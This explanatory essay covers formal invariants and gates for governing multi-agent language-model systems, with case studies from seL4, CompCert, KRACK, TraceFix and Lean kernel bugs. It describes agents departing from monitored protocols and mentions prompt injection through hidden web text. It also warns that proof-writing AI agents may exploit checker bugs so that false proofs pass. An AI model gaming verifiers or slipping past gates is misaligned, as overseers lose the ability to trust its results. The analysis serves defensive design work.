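# Formal invariants for governing multi-agent AI: whether mathematical guarantees can be meaningful for language models

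## Language-model agents, invariants and the proposal to govern by proof

Governing AI agents by formal invariants means writing the rules for a group of agents as mathematical statements, called invariants, about the software system they act in, and then proving that the system can never reach a state where one of them is false. Engineers have long used invariants to reason about databases and distributed systems, and several 2026 papers apply them to agents built on large language models. The word "prove" makes the idea attractive but also easy to misread, because a proof about a payment system is not a proof about the neural network that requests the payments.

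### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers a developer has tuned on text. Given a passage, it returns a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. Software builds a reply by repeatedly picking a fragment, adding it to the passage and running the network again. The network only computes these probabilities, so it cannot move money or send a message on its own.

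An agent is a model plus the software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result, and repeats. The report calls the software that runs this loop the harness. The model acts by making tool calls. It writes text in an agreed format, such as the name of a payment function with a supplier and an amount, and the harness reads that text and runs the function. The model can therefore make a payment only through ordinary software, and the proposal to govern by proof depends on this.

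A multi-agent system has more than one agent, and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Agents can be linked by messages, but Reid and colleagues also count a file system that several agents read and write. In this sense, two agents that spend from the same budget form a multi-agent system even if they never exchange messages.

Such systems were still uncommon in industry in mid-2026, at least as a deliberate design. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly ran internal productivity agents, whose output a person or a test can check, and narrow customer-facing agents under strict limits. The main exceptions were coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel and productivity agents that end up interacting through shared documents and calendars. A team of purchasing agents with a common budget would be slightly ahead of this practice.

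### How organisations govern agents now

Most control over language-model agents comes from four methods. Developers train the model so that it tends to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The organisation that deploys it adds instructions in plain language, such as "do not spend more than 100,000 dollars". Filters check the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them, and the filter is often a second language model acting as a judge. The harness can also wait for a person's approval before taking consequential actions.

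Each of these helps but fails at some rate. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which agents leaked private information in roughly 40% of multi-party meeting summaries, although their prompts contained explicit privacy instructions. For model-based judges, they cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so a second model is a less independent check than it looks. Neither figure concerns purchasing, and newer models may well do better, but a lower failure rate would still give no reason to expect zero failures.

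Human approval has a different weakness, which is that agents act faster than people can review, and the volume grows with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues describe the result as oversight saturation, in which reviewers come to over-trust the automated output, grow less attentive as approval requests repeat, and start to approve by reflex, possibly long before any visible failure. They propose capping the load per reviewer, sending only risky or irreversible actions to people, and inserting known errors into the approval queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

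The same report organises the wider job around attribution (which agent and which person caused an outcome), authorisation (whether an agent had a mandate to act), oversight and evaluation. Some of its recommended controls are already exact rules that software can enforce, such as fixed formats for what one agent hands to another, a fresh permission check at every privileged action, and hard caps on resources. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 finds that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the system-level risks of interacting agents. Its five headings for action are identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise, and they do not include proof.

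### The proposal

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) makes the case for proof with a simple example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the situation. If both spend these amounts at once, the system goes $5,000 over budget. According to Sterling, current agent frameworks either avoid the problem by keeping the agents apart or rely on another language model to judge whether a change is acceptable. Sterling instead wants the architecture to preserve the rule "the system can spend at most $100,000" as an invariant.

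In this architecture, agents may only propose changes. A single component, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, has access to the whole state, tests each proposal against a list of invariants, and either commits the change or rejects it and logs the reason. The name is a little misleading, since the meta-agent is a checklist in ordinary code and uses no model. This kind of component, which lets through only requests that satisfy the rules, is called a gate.

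The problem extends beyond money. Sterling built the system for billing rules on drug tests in an Arizona health programme, which covers a number of tests that depends on how long a patient has been abstinent. A patient in the longest-abstinence tier takes a detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick test detects opioids, which resets the tier, and the provider orders a second detailed test the same day. A billing agent working from the old tier would class the second detailed test as covered, but it isn't, because the new tier allows only one detailed test in seven days.

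Other papers share this form. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) models an agent's environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, an initial state and a fixed set of security axioms. A barrier rejects any action that would lead to a state violating the axioms. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models an agent's handling of actions, budget and obligations as a system with 273 reachable states, and reports that five invariants, including one about acting within budget, hold in all of them.

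### States, transitions and the purchase that goes wrong

Suppose a company runs four agents. A research agent finds products and prices, two buying agents place orders, and a reviewing agent checks orders against what the company needs. The buying agents share a budget of 100,000 dollars.

The state of this system is the set of recorded facts about it at one moment, such as the total spent so far. A transition is a single permitted change to those facts, such as recording a payment. A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A predicate is a function that returns true or false for a given state, such as "total spent is at most 100,000 dollars". A state is reachable if some series of transitions leads to it from a starting state. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, for students of distributed systems, defines an invariant as a set of states that contains every reachable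 state. Equivalently, an invariant is a predicate that is true in every reachable state, which is a much stronger condition than having been true in every test so far.

Now let each buyer follow a sensible instruction: before paying, read the ledger and check that the purchase fits. The following trace is possible.

1. Buyer A reads the ledger, which shows nothing spent.
2. Buyer B reads the ledger, which still shows nothing spent.
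3. Buyer A checks that 60,000 fits within 100,000, pays, and records the payment.
4. Buyer B makes the same check on the figure it read earlier, pays 60,000, and records the payment.

The company has spent 120,000 dollars, and both checks passed. Neither model misread its instructions or made an arithmetic error, so a better-trained model with the same instructions could produce the same trace. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 workshop poster by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, states the general worry that agents can each be well aligned and still produce unsafe outcomes together when they share a finite resource.

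Database engineers call this failure write skew, a term from *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson et al., 1995). Two transactions read overlapping data, each writes a different item, and together the writes break a constraint that links the items. The paper gives an example very close to that of the two buyers. A rule limits a set of job tasks to eight hours in total, but two transactions each find seven hours and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Jepsen's reference page *A5B (Write Skew)* gives a similar example with two electricians. Each finds 160 of a panel's 200 amps in use and installs a 30-amp circuit, bringing the total to 220.

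Some databases give each transaction a frozen snapshot of the data and cancel it at the end if another transaction has meanwhile changed the same item. That doesn't prevent the overspending here, because each buyer adds its own payment record. If both buyers instead overwrote one shared total, the failure would be a lost update, which is arguably worse. Each would write "60,000 spent", so the ledger would end at 60,000 and the rule would appear to hold although 120,000 had been spent.

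### The repair

*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) works out exactly when separate parties can keep an invariant without coordinating. Roughly, it must be possible to merge any two valid states that the parties reach independently into a state that is still valid. The paper's standard example of failure is concurrent withdrawals from one balance, and purchases from a shared budget fail for the same reason. The buyers therefore have to coordinate, unless the company splits the money in advance. Two separate budgets of 50,000 dollars would require no further communication, but neither buyer could make a 60,000-dollar purchase.

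Coordination takes time. Bailis and colleagues calculate that servers in Virginia and Oregon can make about 12 changes a second if they must agree on each one. This is a severe limit for a large database, but a purchasing team will hardly notice it.

The most direct fix is to make the check and the payment a single step, so that no other payment can come between them. This works when payment is instant. But a purchase may take hours while the reviewing agent examines it or a person approves it, and locking the whole budget for that time would stop the other buyer. Checking at the start and again at the end avoids the lock, but an approved order may then fail at the last moment because the money is gone.

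O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, solved this for databases with reservations. A transaction requests an amount, and if the test succeeds, the system reserves that amount and guarantees that the transaction can use it later, whatever other transactions do. O'Neil had in mind long transactions, including ones where a person intervenes halfway, which is similar to agents waiting for review.

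For the purchasing team, let *s* be the amount spent and *r* the amount reserved, both zero at the start. Only three transitions change these numbers, and each happens in one indivisible step. The last two columns show how each transition affects *s + r* and *r*, assuming that *s + r* was at most 100,000 and *r* was at least 0 beforehand.

| Transition | Allowed only if | Effect | *s + r* afterwards | *r* afterwards |
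|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve *x* | *x* > 0 and *s + r + x* ≤ 100,000 | *r* rises by *x* | at most 100,000, by the condition | higher than before, so at least 0 |
| Pay *x* | 0 < *x* ≤ *r* | *x* moves from *r* to *s* | unchanged | *r − x*, at least 0 by the condition |
| Release *x* | 0 < *x* ≤ *r* | *r* falls by *x* | lower than before | *r − x*, at least 0 by the condition |

When the bad trace is rerun under these rules, buyer A reserves 60,000. Buyer B then asks for 60,000, and the gate computes 0 + 60,000 + 60,000 and refuses the request. Buyer B can still reserve up to 40,000, or wait in case buyer A releases its reservation.

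### Why the proof needs a stronger statement than the rule

The company wants *s* to be at most 100,000 in every reachable state. There is no limit to the number of possible traces, so we prove this by induction instead of examining each one. An inductive invariant is a predicate that is true at the start and that every transition preserves, so it stays true however long the system runs.

The rule fails the second part of this test. A state with *s* = 60,000 and *r* = 60,000 satisfies "*s* is at most 100,000". A payment of 60,000 is allowed from that state, since it is no more than *r*, and it leads to *s* = 120,000. The University of Washington lecture calls such a pair of states a counterexample to induction. It does not show that the system can overspend, because no sequence of transitions produces the first state; the second reservation would have failed. The rule is therefore an invariant,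 but it cannot be proved one step at a time because it does not limit *r* and so cannot exclude states where *r* is too large.

The lecture's method is to strengthen the predicate until it rules out the offending state, then try again. Here the stronger predicate is "*s + r* is at most 100,000, and *r* is at least 0". Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, gives the three conditions that complete the argument. *Inv* denotes the stronger predicate and *I* denotes the rule.

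- *Inv* holds in every initial state. At the start *s* and *r* are both 0, so it does.
- If *Inv* holds and any one transition occurs, *Inv* holds afterwards. The table checks this for reserving, paying and releasing. Everything else the agents do, such as searching for prices or writing a review, leaves *s* and *r* alone.
- *Inv* implies *I*. Since *r* is at least 0, *s* is no greater than *s + r*, which is at most 100,000.

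The proof depends on the condition that *r* is at least 0. If the software did not require positive amounts, and only looked up a reservation by its number before paying it, a buyer could request a reservation of minus 50,000, perhaps through a sign error. The sum *s + r* is below 100,000, so the request passes, and *r* becomes −50,000. A second request, for 150,000, brings *s + r* to exactly 100,000 and passes too. Paying the second reservation raises *s* to 150,000, while *s + r* is still 100,000. Attempting the proof would have exposed the mistake at the first reservation, where the predicate "*r* is at least 0" fails.

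Lamport says that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive, and that finding a stronger one that is inductive is hard even with practice. The purchasing example is easy because adding one variable is enough.

A program called a model checker can do some of the work by visiting every reachable state of a small model. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* uses one on its 273 states. The checker also finds the shortest counterexample in each of five models that the paper breaks on purpose, which is some evidence that the checks can detect errors. The number of states can become too large for this method fairly quickly. The purchasing system has 66 reachable combinations of *s* and *r* if money is counted in steps of 10,000 dollars, but about fifty trillion if it is counted in cents. The inductive proof is the same few lines in either case.

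### What the proof leaves out, and what it needs

No condition in the table mentions a language model. The amount *x* is any number that any agent may request, at any moment and for any reason. The model might have misunderstood its task, been manipulated by hidden text on a supplier's web page, or be trying to overspend. Different requests produce different traces, and the proof covers every trace. In Sterling's main theorem, an "oracle" supplies an arbitrary sequence of model and tool responses, and the invariants hold for every such sequence. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* likewise claims a result independent of the model's output. The company can therefore swap in a new model without redoing the proof, but it would have to remeasure a failure rate like the 40% for leaked information.

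The proof depends on the rest of the system. The gate must be the only way to spend, because a buyer that also holds a company card can ignore *r*. The running code must match the table, and the check must use current figures. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) requires the gate to test and commit an action against the same version of the state, or to test it again if the version changes. The paper acknowledges that its formal model states these requirements but does not establish that they are met. Sterling recommends a separate monitoring layer around the agents because real software has bugs.

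Releasing a reservation is harmless within the ledger, but the ledger may not match the bank. Suppose the gate sends a payment order, gets no reply for an hour, and releases the money on the assumption that the order failed. If the bank then executes the order, the money has left the account while the ledger shows it as available, and a later purchase can take the real total over 100,000 without violating the invariant. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* therefore also asks for a durable record of each intended outside action, and for a rule that makes the action safe to repeat or compensates for it.

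Sterling says that the theorems can be modified to include a human supervisor, but also that humans may commit changes that violate invariants. If so, the simplest remaining guarantee is that no agent's proposal will break the budget, which is weaker than a guarantee that nothing will. He also says that the theorem doesn't cover badly chosen rules. If someone sets the budget at 100,000 dollars when it should have been 10,000, the system will still enforce the 100,000-dollar limit.

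### Four things a guarantee can be about

Most of these qualifications concern what the guarantee covers, which for agents could be the network, its outputs, the system, or the world.

A guarantee about the network concerns the mathematical function it computes. For the purchasing team, one such guarantee might be that, for every prompt in a precisely described set, the buyer's model gives any request above 60,000 dollars a probability below one in a million. Proving this would require reasoning about the network's internal numbers over all those prompts at once, which the budget proof does not do.

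Outputs are the texts and tool calls that the model produces. One can guarantee that every request that passes a format check names an approved supplier and a positive amount, or claim with a stated confidence that no more than one request in a thousand is malformed. Software can check an output without analyzing the network that produced it. But both requests for 60,000 dollars in the write-skew trace were individually valid, so a guarantee about each output separately would have allowed both.

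The guarantee that *s* is at most 100,000 in every reachable state applies to the system, meaning the agents, the gate and the ledger together. The inductive proof establishes this guarantee, provided the software behaves as the table describes.

A guarantee about the world would be, for example, that no more than 100,000 dollars leaves the company's accounts, or that the company receives the goods it paid for. Proving such a guarantee requires a formal description of banks, suppliers and anything else that can affect the outcome, and the result holds only as far as that description is accurate. The Guaranteed Safe AI research programme aims for guarantees of this type. The gate's ledger contains only *s* and *r*, so a buyer can send 60,000 dollars to a nonexistent supplier and still satisfy every condition in the table.

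## What proofs of software and protocols have delivered

The inductive proof that the purchasing team cannot overspend covers a table with three transitions. A company would instead run several thousand lines of code, which could contain mistakes that the table does not. Engineers have been trying to prove properties of real software since the 1970s, so there is now a reasonable record of how much work such proofs take, which errors they remove and where the remaining errors turn up.

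### Proving code and checking designs

To produce a machine-checked proof of code, someone writes a specification (a formal statement of what the program must do) and then a proof that the code meets it on every possible input. A program called a proof assistant (Isabelle, Coq or Lean in the cases below) checks each step. Until recently, finding the proof required a person with rare skills.

The usual goal is refinement, which means that the specification allows everything the code can do. Once refinement holds, many facts about the specification also hold for the code. This helps because the specification is shorter and easier to reason about.

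In model checking, an engineer writes a small model of the design, in a language such as Lamport's TLA+, and lists the properties it should have, but doesn't have to find a proof. If any reachable state violates one of those properties, the model checker prints the steps that lead to it. Given a model of two buyers who each read the ledger before paying, it would print the four-step overspend almost at once.

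Model checking examines a model of the design, which has to be finite and fairly small, rather than the code itself. It can confirm that reserving money before paying is a sound design, but it would miss a bug that made the program check the balance in yesterday's copy of the ledger. A proof of the code would catch that bug but would take much more work.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and which programs may communicate. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved in Isabelle that its C code refines an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. It follows that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and cannot be subverted by malformed requests, as long as the assumptions of the proof hold.

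The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 7,500 verified lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into reusable tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take about 6 person-years.

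Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had already turned up. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that nobody had updated after a change. None was a deep flaw in an algorithm, because an earlier stage of the proof had already dealt with the design. That stage led to about 500 changes in the two levels of specification, roughly half of them because of bugs.

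Establishing invariants took about 80% of the work in the design stage of the seL4 proof. The budget rule needed one extra variable to become inductive, whereas seL4 needed more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on each other. One of them is that a thread must be waiting for a reply if a certain permission to reply to it exists anywhere in memory.

This also explains why some software changes take much more proof work than others. In one case the team added a system call that bundled several existing ones, which took a day to build and less than a week to verify. In another it added single-use reply permissions. The new code came to less than 5% of the kernel, but it broke invariants throughout, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. For a company with a verified gate, a new rule that touches nothing else would probably take little work to verify, but changing what counts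 as a reservation could take a lot, even if the change is only ten lines.

Klein and colleagues also chose a design they could verify. Concurrent programs are much harder to verify than sequential ones, so the kernel runs on one processor with interrupts mostly switched off, and most of its operations finish before anything else can start. The purchasing gate uses the same approach by handling each reservation in one indivisible step.

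Once the code proof existed, proving further guarantees took much less work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes a proof of authority confinement. The system's designer specifies the most authority each program may ever have, subject to a few conditions, such as that separate parts of the system cannot pass permissions to each other. The theorem is that no program ever acquires more than this. It is an invariant in the sense used here, since the proof shows that every kernel operation preserves it. It also holds whatever the untrusted programs do, just as a gate treats a language model as untrusted. This proof and another showing that programs cannot modify data without permission together took about 7 person-months, because the team could work on the specification and use the refinement proof to extend the results to the code.

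According to the 2014 paper, the whole project cost $362 per line of code, and repeating it would cost $127 per line. The industry rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification, which gives weaker assurance than proof. So proof was already competitive in cost for software that somebody would otherwise certify to that standard, though most software never comes near it.

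### The trusted base

A proof about seL4 is a proof that the kernel behaves correctly if certain other things do. These other things are the trusted base: everything that must work as assumed for the proof to say anything about the running system. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually clear example, because the maintainers list the contents:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others
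- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- the hardware, including the correct handling of its memory caches
- devices that can write to memory directly, which must be absent or well behaved
- the axioms of the logic, and Isabelle's ability to check this proof correctly

The maintainers think that anyone who worries about the result should worry about the assumptions on code and hardware before worrying about Isabelle.

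In 2009 the list included the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions. The team later spent two person-years on a tool that checks the compiler's output for seL4, so on supported processors the compiler no longer has to be correct. Developers can therefore remove items from a trusted base and know roughly how much work each removal takes.

The proof that seL4 keeps secrets assumes that the formal model includes every channel through which information can leak, but seL4's maintainers acknowledge that it doesn't. For example, a program may still learn something from how long an operation takes. The theorem is valid for the channels in the model, so a user who cares about timing has to deal with it by other means.

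The trusted base for the purchasing team's budget would contain the gate's code, the software that runs it, the database, and the arrangement that keeps the bank credentials away from the agents, but not the language model.

### CompCert, and a test with a control group

CompCert is a C compiler with a Coq proof that the machine instructions it produces behave as the source program does. An early version took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, 14% of which were the compiler's own algorithms. On a small set of benchmarks, the programs it compiled ran about 12% slower than those compiled by GCC, a standard compiler, at its second level of optimisation.

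A compiler must assign a program's variables to a small number of hardware registers, and good methods for doing so are hard to prove correct. CompCert uses an unverified method and gates its results with a small verified checker, which stops the compilation if two variables in use at the same time would share a register. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the unverified method works.

Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, allowed a direct comparison between CompCert and ordinary compilers. Testers run each program through several compilers and look for disagreements. Csmith's developers found bugs in every compiler they tried and reported 325 in total, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used compilers.

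The testers found errors in CompCert too, but none in the optimising stages, where they had found errors in all the other compilers. Six were silent errors, where the compiler produced wrong instructions without warning, and these came from its unverified front end. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could thus produce an instruction that doesn't exist on the processor, although the next tool in the chain rejected it. The proof was sound in both cases. CompCert's main developer extended the verified part, and about six processor-years of further testing found no wrong output in the development version of early 2011.

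This is arguably the best single piece of evidence that proof works on code, because ten other compilers underwent the same kind of test. For seL4, we have to guess how many bugs a conventional kernel of the same size would have had.

### TLA+ at Amazon, and the HACMS attacks

Amazon's engineers have used TLA+ since 2011 on the systems behind its cloud services. In a 2015 article, Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon described a fault in the design of DynamoDB, a large database, that could have lost data. The shortest trace that exposed it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it, because nobody would think of that particular sequence of failures and recoveries. Engineers learned TLA+ well enough to get useful results in two or three weeks. That is far less effort than seL4 required, but the results cover only the design, and Amazon still had to rely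 on ordinary methods to make the code follow it.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested verified software against professional attackers in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter in languages that rule out common memory errors, and they proved properties of some components. The attackers had taken over the original vehicle, but they could not take over the rebuilt one when given the source code and about six weeks.

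The programme later put seL4 on the mission computer of a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The attackers started with full control of an unverified Linux system that handled the camera, and they still could not reach the flight-critical software. The designers had proved almost nothing about Linux. They assumed that an attacker might control it completely and relied on seL4 to confine it. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, but it can test assumptions that the proof depends on and cannot test itself.

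### Two failures, and where the fault lay

Distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate over an unreliable network, resemble a team of agents more than a kernel does. In 2017, Fonseca and others examined three such systems that had machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers, and others caused wrong results to be returned to users.

Most of these bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk, which did not behave as the proofs assumed. For instance, the proofs assumed that saved data would survive a restart, but this code could lose it if a crash came at a bad moment. A few bugs were in the specifications, and a few were in the verification tools or the scripts that run them. The study found no errors in the protocols themselves, although protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

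In an agent system, the gate's connecting layer would be the code that turns a model's text into a request, calls the bank and writes to the ledger, so testers should look there first. Fonseca and others built a tool for testing such boundaries, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

The other failure concerns Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers published a security proof of this handshake in 2005. Twelve years later, Vanhoef and Piessens published KRACK, an attack on the same handshake.

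1. The access point sends the third message, and the laptop installs the key and replies.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The laptop installs the same key a second time, which resets a counter whose values must never repeat under one key.
4. The laptop encrypts new data with old counter values, and the attacker can use the repetition to decrypt some of it.

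The 2005 proof established that the key stays secret and that the two sides agree on it, and both properties hold throughout the attack. The formal model did not describe key installation, so it could not express the requirement that a device install each key only once. The theorem is correct, but the specification was at fault because it omitted this property, which users needed.

A purchasing gate could fail in much the same way if its connecting code repeated a payment order whenever the bank's reply got lost. The company could then pay twice while every proved property held, unless someone had also required each approval to cause at most one transfer.

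### Checking how agents coordinate

Agents that share files, locks and messages have the same problems as other concurrent programs. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to such agents and has a language model write the design. The system has the following stages.

1. From a description in plain language, a model lists the agents, the shared resources and the message channels, along with the kinds of message each channel may carry.
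2. The model writes the steps that each agent should follow in PlusCal, a notation that a tool translates into TLA+. Where an agent has to make a judgement, such as approving an order or sending it back, the model writes down both options.
3. A model checker called TLC explores every order of events and every such choice, up to fixed limits. It looks for deadlocks (states in which no agent can continue), for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or messages left over at the end.
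4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the trace and edits the steps. The cycle repeats until TLC finds nothing.
5. The verified steps go into each agent's prompt, and a monitor rejects any use of a lock or channel that is not on the original list.

One common error in their results has a simple equivalent in the purchasing team. Suppose the reviewing agent expects two orders and stops after handling both. Buyer A's payment then fails, so it resubmits the order and waits for an answer that will never come. A test in which payments always succeed would miss this error. TLC also checks the case where the payment fails and returns the trace. Keeping the reviewer running until both buyers report that they have finished fixes the error.

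Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks of their own design, with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the protocols. The model got 30 right at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. All 48 passed after at most four repairs each, and 20 of the 29 repairs were for deadlocks. Tasks that involved only locks passed at the first attempt, while the failures came from combinations of messages, retries and branches. TLC checked each verified protocol within a minute, including one with 7.7 million states. So a strong model can usually write a plausible protocol, but on hard tasks it needs the checker to catch its errors.

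The paper then tests agents running these protocols in simulated tasks. Each row of the table covers 432 runs with GPT-5 mini, a fairly small model. "Monitored" is the design described above. "Mediated" means ordinary software handles all locks and messages for the agents. "Prompt only" keeps the verified steps in the prompt but removes the monitor's list, and "chat only" leaves the agents to coordinate through conversation.

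| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a resource conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 81.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| Mediated | 44.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Chat only | 29.3% | 32.6% | 61.2% |

TLC had shown every protocol to be free of deadlock, but 8.8% of the monitored runs still got stuck. Xia and colleagues explain that the prompt specifies the order of steps but the monitor does not enforce it, and agents sometimes depart from it. The deadlock guarantee therefore applied to a protocol that the agents did not always follow. Software does enforce the locks in the running system, and the monitored and mediated runs recorded no lock violations, compared with 879 in the chat-only runs.

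The verified protocol is still useful as advice. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, where only the protocol changed, verified protocols cut the share of stuck runs from 31.1% to 14.1% and raised average completion from 72.6% to 82.1%. These improvements are large, but they are measured rates rather than guarantees, like the results one would report for a better prompt.

The mediated runs, which had full enforcement, got stuck least often but completed fewer than half of the tasks, because the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A company that wanted hard guarantees would presumably try to enforce only the few properties it considers essential and leave the agents otherwise free. Xia and colleagues suggest an intermediate option, in which the monitor tracks which step each agent has reached.

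The verification also has limits. By default, TLC allowed at most three waiting messages per channel, and it did not check that the work ever finishes, since a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting an order. Five of the repairs were responses to TLC running out of time. Some of these simplified the model and dropped behaviour that the task required. TLC's result is valid for the simpler protocol, but that protocol may differ somewhat from the one intended.

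### When language models write the proofs

The 20 person-years of work behind seL4 help explain why few organisations have verified any software. Language models may change this by writing proofs, since a proof assistant can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. ARIA, a British public funder, is spending £22 million through its *Safeguarded AI* programme on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software secure.

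The clearest measured case is lean-zip, a compression library written and proved in Lean. Kim Morrison, a developer at the organisation that maintains Lean, directed the work, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did much of it. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 agent sessions and 653 merged changes between 19 February and 22 April 2026. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than about a gigabyte returns exactly the original data.

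Two months is very short compared with the years that seL4 took, but the projects are not alike. A compression library has no interrupts or memory hardware to reason about, and this one was written in the proof assistant's own language, so the proof needed no formal account of C. The statement to prove is also short, and not quite sufficient by itself, because a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. The project has further proofs about the compression format, but the example shows why people still need to read the theorems even if they never read the proofs. It seems safe to conclude that AI has greatly reduced the work needed for proofs of this kind, but it is too early to say by how much for systems like seL4.

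*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post of April 2026, describes a later attempt by an outsider to break lean-zip. The writer removed the theorems to hide that the code had been verified, then set a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 automated testing programs for about 19 hours and tried some 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

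The less surprising one was in the code that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. This code reads the size of a compressed file from the archive and requests that much memory without checking whether the number is plausible, so a 156-byte archive that claims to contain several exabytes crashes the program. Here the fault was a missing specification. The round-trip theorem couldn't have helped, because it concerns data that the library itself has compressed, and an attacker will send something else.

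The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. The computer keeps this sum in 64 bits, so it wraps around to 0 at 2^64, and if *n* is 2^64 − 1 the result is 23. The runtime then allocates 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. The bug was in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean at the time.

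### When the checker is wrong

In the cases so far, the proof checker accepted only correct proofs, apart from the faulty tools in the 2017 study. But on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because it exploited an error in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The same error could have been used to prove any statement.

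Projects that need high assurance often run a second, independently written checker. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative checker for Lean. According to the Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The nanoda developers had fixed theirs a few days earlier, so the current version would have rejected the proof. The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date.

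Lean (2026) released a fix on 28 July, within hours of a clear report. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the September release of Lean (2026) fixed three more found through adversarial testing with AI. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

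How much this matters depends on who writes the proofs. Only a program that sends specially built input straight to the kernel could trigger the July bugs, and an honest mathematician is unlikely to write one by accident. So there is little reason to doubt older results such as lean-zip's main theorem. The risk is greater if a company accepts proofs from strangers. A security notice on Openwall (2026) warns that a project could import false results through a malicious software package even with Lean's strictest checks switched on.

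The situation is also different when an AI agent writes the proof and succeeds only if the checker accepts it. An agent that searches hard enough for anything the checker will accept may find a bug in the checker before it finds a proof. Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug, and a Lean developer suspected that models had become good enough to find such bugs themselves. A company that has its agents verify their own gate should therefore treat the proof files as untrusted input and run current versions of at least two checkers on a machine that the agents can't modify.

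## Which governance rules can be stated as formal properties

The Wi-Fi handshake had a correct proof and still failed, because nobody had written down the property that users needed. A company with a purchasing team has to write down its rules before it can prove anything, and some of the rules it is likely to want, such as "every order gets an answer" and "no supplier learns what a competitor quoted", are not invariants. Both rules can be defined exactly, but they need different proofs from the budget rule, and a gate that only refuses requests cannot enforce either exactly.

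### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is the set of runs that count as acceptable, and a program has the property if all its possible runs are in that set. The paper then defines two classes of properties.

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
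- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation in *P*.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair it. If the total spent reaches 120,000 dollars on Tuesday, a refund on Wednesday doesn't undo Tuesday's violation of the limit. No finite record can show that a liveness property has been violated. An order that has waited three weeks for an answer may still get one tomorrow.

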